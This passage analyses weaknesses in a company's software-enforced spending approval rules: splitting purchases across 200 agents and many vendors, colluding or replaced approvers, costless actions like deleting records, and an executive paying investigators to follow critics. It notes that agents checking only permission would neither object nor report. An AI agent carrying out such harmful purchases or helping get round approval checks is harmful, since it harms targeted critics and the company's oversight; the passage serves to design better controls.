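The limit is weaker against large numbers of small orders. Suppose the chief executive gives 200 agents the same grant as the purchasing agent, up to $5,000 per order and $20,000 a month. Together they can spend $4 million a month without any order needing approval. The matrix limits single contracts, which was usually enough because an executive has time to sign only so many. The rule against splitting will catch orders for the same vendor and purpose, but not 800 orders spread over 200 vendors. The company also needs a limit on total spending under all grants from one office.

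Placing 800 orders a month through employees would also involve many people, and some of them might object or tell the board. Agents that check only whether an order is permitted would do neither, and the engine has no rule about whether a purchase is harmful. An executive could pay private investigators $4,800 at a time to follow the company's critics, and each order would be a valid purchase of services. Actions that cost nothing, such as deleting records, don't reach any threshold. A board can add some of these actions to its reserved matters, but only if it anticipates them.

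Requiring a second approver helps only if that person is independent. If the finance director and the general counsel agree to approve a false invoice, it will pass the engine's check because it has valid approvals from two different people. A chief executive who can appoint and dismiss the general counsel may also get around the check by replacing one who refuses with one who will approve. The board should therefore reserve the power to appoint and remove anyone whose approval the chief executive needs, and the directory should accept those changes only with the board's authorization.

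None of this restrains the board. If the directors set the chief executive's limit at $1 billion, the engine will enforce that limit as exactly as the old one, and the rules will still pass every test. The shareholders or a court would then have to correct the board's decision.
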